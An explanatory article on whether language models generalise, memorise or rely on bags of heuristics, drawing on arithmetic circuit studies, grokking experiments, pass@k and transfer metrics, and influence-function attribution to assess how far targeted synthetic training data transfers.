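# Generalisation, memorisation and heuristics in language models, and how far targeted synthetic data transfers

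## The question, the terms and what each answer predicts

A large language model is a neural network that, given a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It can write an essay, a computer program or a proof by producing one token after another. Researchers disagree about what explains this ability. Training may give a model skills that carry over to problems unlike any in its training data, or it may give the model a very large stock of memorised patterns and weak rules that together cover most of what people ask.

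This question matters in practice because developers train models on synthetic data, meaning training material that a machine generates. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million synthetic accounting exercises. If skills carry over, the model might also get better at tax law or at planning a project. If the model instead learns separate, narrow skills, it will get better only at accounting, and the developer will need new data for every other domain.

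### How a model acquires its abilities

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Developers feed the network text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The text need not come from people. The pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, combined web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task.

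Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. In a simple use of targeted data, the *K2-Horizon* developers run a final round of fine-tuning to close gaps found in testing, such as unfamiliar formats for agent software. According to *Controllable AI*, fine-tuning mostly draws out and shapes abilities that the base model already has. If so, a gain after fine-tuning is only weak evidence that the model has learned anything new.

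In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying supplied answers. A person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker gives the score, for instance by running a program's tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives mathematics and code as the typical uses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, says that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. This is true of any single update, but thousands of updates in a row might still lead a model to solutions that the base model would practically never have produced. The guide's point therefore does not settle whether reinforcement learning creates skills.

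### Three ways to add 36 and 59

Generalisation is correct performance on problems that differ from the training examples, but the definition is of little use without specifying how much they differ. Classical learning theory, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The theory compares two error rates. The empirical error L_S(h) is the share of training examples that a model h gets wrong, and the true risk L_D(h) is the probability that h gets a new case wrong. The difference between them, |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|, is the generalisation gap. People who ask whether language models generalise usually mean something more demanding, such as success on longer problems or a different subject, which a small gap does not guarantee.

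Memorisation means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them or their answers. In learning theory, interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly, whether by memorising it or by finding the rule behind it, but in popular debate the word often means answering questions that lie between known examples. A heuristic is a simple rule that helps on some inputs and fails on others. For example, "if both numbers are even, the sum is even" narrows down the answer to 24 + 68 but doesn't help with 24 + 67. A bag of heuristics is a collection of many weak heuristics that combine to give the right answer without a single general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied the phrase to the way several language models do arithmetic.

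A lookup table stores the answer to 36 + 59 as an entry. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a complete table for them would be tiny compared with a language model.

A bag of heuristics finds an answer by combining rules that each give only part of it. For 36 + 59, one rule places the sum of a number in the mid-thirties and a number in the high fifties between 88 and 97. Another gives a final 5 whenever the last digits are 6 and 9. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so together the two rules give 95.

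The exact procedure is longhand addition: 6 + 9 makes 15, write 5, carry 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9.

| Sum | Lookup table | Bag of heuristics | Exact procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59, in the training data | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 47 + 38, absent from the training data | no entry | 85 | 85 |
| 4,736 + 2,859, longer than any training sum | no entry | ends in 5, size unreliable | 7,595 |

Scores on familiar sums don't show which of these mechanisms a model uses. On a two-digit pair missing from the training data, only the lookup table fails. The bag of heuristics fails on longer sums, unless training has also supplied rules for thousands, in which case the tester needs even longer sums. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) warns more generally that unseen test items may share local patterns with the training data, so high test accuracy does not by itself show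 whether a model has learned the rule or a shortcut.

A real model may not match any column exactly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model does this sum. Researchers found that one path through the network computes the rough size of the answer, a parallel path computes the last digit, and the two combine. This is neither a memorised table nor longhand addition. Each path is a heuristic, but together they could handle many pairs that never occurred in training.

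### Why the answers overlap

Deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data. This conflicts with classical statistics, in which a model flexible enough to fit every quirk of its data should do badly on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, so they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. With the true labels, the same kinds of network fitted the training data and also classified new images well.

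This is usually called benign overfitting, though Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation". It is well documented, but researchers have not agreed on an explanation. A popular one is that, among all the models that fit the data perfectly, training favours simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because proofs connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and no comparable theorem covers the simplicity of an individual model.

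In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 four-digit sums, of which 5% had false answers. By the end, the model reproduced the false answers and also added unseen numbers almost perfectly. Early in training, it gave the correct answers even on the corrupted items, and only later switched to the false ones. The model memorised the false answers by building on its addition mechanism, which remained after the switch. On about half of the corrupted items, the researchers could still read the first digit of the true sum from a middle layer, before the last layer replaced it with the memorised digit.

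Liu and Lu used far more noise. They trained networks on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The networks memorised errors, which badly corrupted their answers on new pairs. But the correct rule for this task has a wave-like form, and when the researchers kept only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new pairs became nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, although their answers alone would have suggested they had not.

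Both experiments used very small networks on clean tasks, and overfitting is often not fully benign. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) presents evidence that noisy training data lowers the accuracy of many standard deep networks somewhat on new cases, but doesn't ruin it. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a network as learning the common structure and the oddities together, then relying on the structure when a new case is not too close to a memorised one. If this is right, the damage is limited to cases close to the memorised oddities.

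Some memorising is also necessary. Nobody can work out from the words "kick" and "bucket" that "kick the bucket" means "to die". Dankers (2025) found in a thesis on translation models, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, that memorising certain examples improved performance on new text, and that the models often mistranslated idioms because they had memorised too little and translated word for word.

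A large set of heuristics can be hard to distinguish from general skill. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics would suffice to predict the legal moves in a board game. Much ordinary work may be similar, because most requests resemble earlier ones. If some combination of rules covers 98 requests in 100, users will find the assistant competent, and only the other two requests will show what kind of competence it has. One could reasonably call this general skill. The disagreement over that label would be minor if both sides expected the same performance on longer and stranger problems, but they usually don't.

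### What each view predicts for targeted data

Targeted synthetic data is machine-generated material made to improve one chosen skill or domain. In the earlier example of the million accounting exercises, a model that mainly memorises should improve only on exam questions that repeat the exercises, including semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. Shallow generalisation is slightly wider, with gains that also reach unseen questions on the same test but not related tests.

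If the model mainly learns heuristics and reusable parts, gains should spread to tasks that share a sub-skill. Exercises on compound interest might help with population growth, which uses the same calculation, but not with contract law. If training strengthens something more general, such as the ability to keep track of a long argument or check its own steps, performance on contract law should improve too.

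*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tests the shared-sub-skill prediction fairly directly. The study sorted 2,000 problems by topic (probability or combinatorics) and by method of solution (finding a quantity that stays fixed, or counting the same collection in two ways). It fine-tuned five small base models on one of the four combinations at a time and tested them on combinations they had not trained on. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher after training on problems that shared only the target's method than after training on problems that shared only its topic. The gap was 14.3 points on a second set of problems with different topics and methods. Yet the same-topic problems were worded more like the targets. In one model, Qwen, same-topic training lowered accuracy by 6.3 points.

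This result is hard to explain if the model only matches surface patterns. It is also far from broad transfer, since it was all within mathematics. Some of the base models started from low scores, and Goudarzi and colleagues caution that such scores depend partly on the prompt and on how the grader extracts an answer. Part of each gain may therefore come from learning to present answers properly. But that affects both kinds of training, so it does not obviously explain the difference between them.

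How the data was made also matters. Goudarzi and colleagues had a language model write their problems and solutions. Procedural data, such as the four-digit sums of Du and colleagues, comes from a simple algorithm. Model-written data reflects the knowledge and habits of the model that wrote it. If training on it improves a distant skill, the student model may have picked up facts or style from the teacher model, and practice at the targeted skill may have contributed little. Procedural data contains almost no facts about the world, so a distant gain is stronger evidence that the practice itself transferred. Correct answers are also easy to guarantee in procedural data, whereas an audit of the 2,000 model-written problems found 83 with inconsistent answers, which the researchers replaced.

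A result that matches one of these predictions doesn't prove the corresponding answer. A broad gain can come simply from a model learning to end its answers in the format that the grader requires. And a model that already has a general procedure for a task may gain nothing from more practice, so a lack of transfer doesn't prove memorisation.

### Measuring success and spread

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

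pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong.

Suppose a model gets 3 of 10 attempts right on one problem. For k = 2 there are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of attempts, and C(7, 2) = 21 of them contain no correct answer, so the problem's pass@2 score is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)², which gives 0.51 here, is biased and on average too low. If a second problem has no correct attempts, it scores 0, and the average pass@2 over the two problems is about 0.27.

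The score depends heavily on k. On 164 programming problems, the model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. A training method that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@100 unchanged has probably made the model produce solutions it could already find more often. If pass@100 rises as well, the model is solving problems that were previously out of its practical reach. A large k is less reliable on questions with short answers, because a hundred attempts will include lucky guesses.

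The transfer ratio roughly measures how far a gain spreads. It is the gain outside the targeted domain divided by the gain inside it. If synthetic accounting data raises the score on an accounting test from 40 to 60 and on a law test from 50 to 52, the ratio is 2/20 = 0.1. A ratio of 1 means equal gains, 0 means no spread, and a negative ratio means the other domain got worse (provided the target improved).

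Low starting scores can badly distort such a number, especially when it uses relative gains. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, defined a Transferability Index. They divide the gain on each test by the starting score, average the results within each group of tests, then divide the other domain's average by the mathematics average and multiply by 100. On other reasoning tasks, one of their fine-tuned models scored +68.6 and another +741.5, although their average gains outside mathematics were similar, at about 15 and 14 points. The second model had improved by less than 5 points in mathematics, against 22 for the first, so its index had a small denominator. Its numerator depended on a single planning test, ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Without that test, its index drops to about −25.

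Measuring gains in plain points avoids dividing by a low starting score, though a small gain on the target still inflates the ratio. As a sensible check, *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) recomputes its results with two other measures and without the cases that started lowest. The values changed, but the main pattern remained.

Ceilings distort the ratio in the opposite direction. If the law score starts at 97, it can rise by at most 3 points, so with a 20-point gain in accounting the ratio can't exceed 0.15, however well the skill transfers. The ratio is also subject to sampling error. On a test of 500 questions with a score near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the 2-point gain in the law example could easily be noise.

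The choice of comparison test may matter most. The accounting data would look broadly useful if the same model were tested on bookkeeping, but narrow if it were tested on poetry. The comparison model also matters, because extra training of any kind can change scores. The 2 points mean more if they remain after subtracting the gain of a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

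## What the circuits inside models compute

Scores on familiar sums don't reveal a model's method, so some researchers change the model's internal activity and watch what happens to the answer. Most of this work concerns arithmetic, where every question has one right answer and people already know several ways to reach it.

### Finding the part that produces an answer

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of neurons that transform the information at a single position. A neuron's activation measures how strongly it responds to the current input.

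To find out which parts matter, Nikankin and colleagues gave a model the prompt "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activation of one component with the value it had on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". This is called activation patching. If the replacement makes 158 less likely, or 38 more likely, the answer depends on that component. The study scored each component by

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

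where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other prompt (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose that patching a component cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The two terms are 2 and 1, so E is 1.5.

The high-scoring components form a candidate circuit, the part of the network thought to produce the answer. To test it, researchers leave the circuit intact and replace the activations of all other components with their averages over many arithmetic prompts, which erases their information about the particular sum. Faithfulness measures how much of the correct answer's score remains. It is 1 for the intact model and 0 when averages replace every component.

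### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without giving them extra arithmetic training. Each prompt combined two whole numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operations, and the answer had to fit in a single token. In Llama3-8B, the arithmetic circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the network turn them into an answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

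Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. A range neuron fires when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in some interval. A modulo neuron fires for a particular remainder, for instance when the first number is even, and a pattern neuron fires for particular digits, such as a 5 in the tens place. Some neurons fire when the two numbers are identical, which in subtraction means the answer is 0. In division, some neurons raise the scores of a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7. The researchers assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the heuristic should cover at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. By this test, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one heuristic.

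For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The table combines this neuron's rule with two invented rules of the same general types and gives each one vote.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
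| 152 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Only 158 gets all three votes. Without the remainder rule, it would tie with 168 and 178. A real network has many overlapping rules of unequal strength, so it can often lose one and still give the right answer. When the researchers silenced all the neurons assigned to one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Silencing neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

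Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the unordered combination of heuristics explains most of the model's accuracy, but they don't give a single figure for it. The faithfulness of 0.96 was measured on a circuit with whole MLP layers, before the neurons were sorted into heuristics, and the 91% is a share of neurons, not of correct answers. The silencing experiments are better evidence, because the researchers could predict from the sum alone which neurons the model would need. These experiments show that the neurons are necessary, but not that the model gets its answers only by combining heuristics.

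The sums the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than the sums it got right, but together these neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer. A shortage of matching heuristics therefore does not seem to explain the mistakes.

By step 23,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers, and the final set built up gradually from there. At each saved checkpoint before the last, neurons that kept their role until the end supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method. But they started at step 23,000 because Pythia was not good enough at arithmetic before then, so they would have missed any earlier period of memorisation. Even the finished model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

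Heuristics could still be tied to one way of writing an arithmetic problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models with symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B got 75% right in symbols, 65% in word problems and 97% in code. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem as code or as a word problem but failed it in symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications, while copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none.

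The copied activations come from late layers, where the answer is already readable, so copying them may partly have transferred the finished answer. The neurons' roles also matched only loosely, with on average 31% having exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the model memorised separate answers for each format.

### More structure in addition

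Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead trained artificial units, called features, to imitate a model's MLPs. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and the researchers could trace which features raised the activity of which others. Anthropic used this method to find the two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59.

Both paths contain small lookup tables. On one path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for "about 92". On the other, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates "ends in 5". When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6, so the paths are separable, but not perfectly.

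The network needs the lookup step's intermediate features, which detect narrower combinations of numbers, because no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A feature that reads two numbers x and y directly has an input of the form g(x) + h(y), and it fires when this is positive. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) is positive. This is also the total input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must fire for at least one of them, although their sums are 4 and 6.

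Ameisen and colleagues see their results as broadly consistent with the "bag of heuristics" account, describing "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". They mainly add that the heuristics are organised into paths with successive stages, which the word "bag" somewhat obscures.

The same parts also work outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in an academic citation, where the model was about to write the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in features for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which would not happen if the model were reading the year from a memorised list of citations.

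Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The main circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, which the model encodes as cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

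Adding numbers then means turning the dials. For 36 + 59, the ten-dial turns 216° for the 6 and 324° for the 9. The total, 540°, is the same position as 180°, which marks 5. The hundred-dial turns 129.6° and then 212.4°, and the total of 342° marks 95. An exact reading of the hundred-dial would be enough, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, against 36° on the ten-dial, so the ten-dial makes the last digit much more reliable.

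To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity for one number with the activity the helix formula predicts for another. This raised the score of the new answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the real activity. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and the evidence was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. They accept that rotation may be one of several methods.

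Rotation and heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that fires whenever the result ends in 5 follows a heuristic, but it also responds to one position on the dial that represents the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, although they also found features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which don't fit a description based on repeating waves.

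All these sums have answers short enough to fit in one token. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. There are nearly 10^30 such problems, so the model can't have memorised them. It writes the answer from left to right, so at each digit it needs the carry from columns it has not yet written.

The researchers found that the model's activity reflects the sum of the current column and a continuous estimate of the carry. For 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The columns to its right add up to 14 and 11, which contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 6. Errors cluster where the value before rounding is close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98 and the model's noisy estimate is 1.01, the digit comes out one too high. This method is fairly close to longhand addition,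 but with an approximate carry. The finding also fits a limitation that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, which is that their models store multi-digit numbers as single tokens and models that handle one digit at a time may work differently.

### Small networks that memorise first

Researchers first found the rotation method in much smaller networks, while studying grokking. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes grokking as a model memorising its training set and beginning to generalise only after prolonged further training. Power and co-workers reported grokking in 2022. Nanda and co-workers then analysed small transformers trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around, and found that the networks placed numbers on circles and added the angles. Ordinary training can therefore produce an exact method, even when test scores stay poor for a long time.

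Small networks can also learn to add longer numbers. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) fully verifies a transformer that adds whole numbers of a fixed length. But that transformer was trained only on addition, whereas a general language model sees sums scattered among trillions of other tokens.

Grokking doesn't always happen. It depends on factors including model size, the amount of data and the strength of weight decay, which pushes weights to stay small during training, according to *Generalization or Memorization* (2025). In the arithmetic experiment in *Too Big to Think*, accuracy levelled off near 98% on familiar kinds of problem but stayed at 0% on held-out problems despite longer training.

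There is some evidence of grokking at a more realistic scale. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through pretraining, during which it saw most of the data only about once. The model went from memorisation to generalisation at different times for different groups of data. If this is typical, a whole model can't be classed as either memorising or generalising, because it may be memorising some material while generalising from other material.

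### When generalisation comes first

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, September 2026) found the opposite order. The researchers trained tiny transformers on an artificial language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence had one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or the end. They trained the models on half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations and tested them on some of the others.

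The design makes memorisation measurable. If a model gives a sentence probability p, the sentence takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over all 60 words at each of the six positions, so each sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in its training data, spreads its probability evenly over the 2 × 10^6 grammatical sentences, so each takes 20.93 bits. If a training sentence takes fewer bits than that, the model must have stored something about that particular combination of words.

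Early in training, the losses on training sentences and new sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits per sentence in all three models compared. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the largest, the loss on training sentences later fell well below it, while the loss on new ones rose again as memorisation damaged a rule the model had already learned. By then, the model gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than almost any new one.

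This resembles the false sums in Du and colleagues' experiment, where the model gave correct answers first and memorised the errors later. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a 2026 proposal by Morris and colleagues that language models memorise until their capacity is full and only then generalise. The order probably depends on the task and the training. Simple statistics about which words follow which reveal word categories, but there is no similarly easy clue for wrap-around addition. Wang and colleagues also trained without weight decay and went through the training sentences 128 times. This is far from ordinary pretraining, so the late damage may matter mainly for text that a large model sees many times.

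### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

Longhand addition also relies on a lookup table, the 100 memorised sums of two one-digit numbers. The method is an algorithm because this table and a rule for carrying, applied column by column, work for numbers of any length. One can therefore ask how many more rules any given collection needs as the problems get bigger.

Range heuristics do badly on this test because each covers only one interval, so the number of rules must grow roughly in proportion to the range of numbers. Remainders do much better. For example, 13 of the numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and 7 of them leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 meets both conditions. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a unique answer whenever the divisors share no factors and multiply to the size of the range.

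McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks learn an approximate version of this method for wrap-around addition. In their simplified model, a network that adds a and b on a circle of n numbers gives each candidate answer k the score

h(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(k − a − b)/n),

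where f₁ to fₘ are the m frequencies that the network has learned. For the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is m. For a wrong answer, the waves fall out of step and partly cancel. Each wave alone is a weak rule that also favours many wrong answers.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of waves needed grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, with n = 113, 17 randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a 95% chance that every wrong answer scores less than half as much as the right one. If n is 10,000 times larger, 39 are enough. An unordered set of weak rules can be exact, and it seems reasonable to call such a set an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues object that no heuristic is likely to cover every result in arithmetic, but no single heuristic has to do so in wrap-around addition.

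But this algorithm only works for a fixed set of numbers. A network with 113 input symbols can't process a 114th, while longhand addition works on numbers of any size. The mechanism in Wen and colleagues' study is closer to longhand because it works column by column, though it is less reliable because it only approximates the carry. The models in Nikankin and colleagues' study are somewhere in between, because their remainder rules scale well but their range rules don't.

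### From short sums to proofs and programs

Most of these studies look at how a network produces a single token, so they don't show that models write proofs or programs with only a bag of heuristics. A proof takes thousands of tokens, and the model can read everything it has already written. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which is not how its circuit had found the answer. But a model that writes out the columns and carries does perform longhand addition, even if it gets each digit from a small lookup table, much as people do.

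A model can therefore use heuristics within each step and still follow an exact procedure across steps, but the heuristics affect reliability. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time. A model that can check and correct its work may do far better, but the circuit studies of short sums provide almost no evidence about that ability.

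The methods also limit what we can conclude. Nikankin and colleagues looked for patterns that people had defined in advance, and traced the circuit only on sums the model got right. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) warns that its tests cannot uniquely identify a model's algorithm, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says a unified account is still out of reach, even for arithmetic. None of the studies examined a model that can produce a research-level proof.

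The most useful finding for targeted training data is probably that models reuse parts for different operations. In Llama3-8B, the sets of important neurons for any two arithmetic operations overlapped by 54% on average, so training on addition might well help or harm subtraction. The verified adder gives more direct evidence. When researchers inserted it into a larger, untrained network and trained the whole network on addition and subtraction, the trained network used the addition circuits extensively for subtraction. This doesn't test transfer, because the network was trained on subtraction too.

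## Tracing answers and test scores back to the training data

Researchers can also estimate which training documents made a given answer more likely, and search the training data for the problems in a given test. A model that looks up stored answers should depend on documents that contain those answers, while one that has learned a procedure should depend on documents that show how to carry it out.

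### What influence functions estimate

The direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the formula

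I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the document and f for the log-probability that the model gives to the answer. L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's text.

The vector −∇L is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push most in directions where that loss would rise steeply. The gradient ∇f describes how the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. A positive score means that counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely.

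Suppose a model has only two weights, and the answer's log-probability rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. Document A pushes the weights by 1 and 3, and document B pushes them by 2 and 0. Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and B scores 4. But if the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 10 along the second, A's score drops to 2 + 3/10 = 2.3, while B's stays at 4.

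For a model with 35 billion weights, the full Hessian would have more than 10^21 entries, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. They applied it only to the MLP weights, so their scores ignore anything the attention heads learned. As a check, they removed the most influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

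### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data that the models shared. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The others asked the smaller model to do two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger model to solve linear equations.

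Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. Documents' influence scores correlated between reasoning questions of the same type in three of the four combinations of model and task. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, so each fact seemed to depend on its own documents. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either. Some of the correlation between reasoning questions, though, seemed to come from how the reasoning steps were formatted.

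The researchers then searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question's answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, but they did find instructions for working it out. Equations or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one. One of these documents contained a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1).

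This is good evidence that the model doesn't just look up stored answers, but the procedures it learns seem narrow. A document's influence on slope questions generally did not predict its influence on other types of reasoning question, which suggests that the model learns separate methods rather than a general ability to reason. Code may be an exception, because it was over-represented among the top documents for reasoning. But it was also over-represented among those that made the right answers less likely, so its net effect is unclear.

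Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, found more influence across domains in fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on a mixture of mathematics and programming examples. Examples had the most influence within their own domain, but mathematics also helped with code and code with mathematics. Hard mathematics problems seemed to help most with both. For a second model, they replaced easy mathematics with hard mathematics and hard code with easy code in the training data, then retrained. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, or three more problems. Its score on 400 programming problems rose from 33.8% to 35.3%, which is within the margin of error. Both domains were still in the training data, so this experiment doesn't measure transfer.

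Ruis and colleagues could rank only a small part of the pretraining data. They acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside this sample, so answers could still be influential. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample did contain documents with answers to reasoning steps, and those documents ranked low. That argument works for arithmetic, where they found such documents for 13 of 20 questions. For slopes and equations, they found only three answers to reasoning steps, so few answers in the sample could have ranked highly.

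### How reliable the rankings are

Later studies tested influence functions on knowledge that researchers could trace to specific training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns v2. EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time when the model learned each fact from one document, but only 45% of its top 50 were right when the model learned each fact from 50 documents. TRAK, a related method, dropped from about 90% to below 10%. On invented rules for sorting objects by their properties, no method of this family found more than 32% of the right documents.

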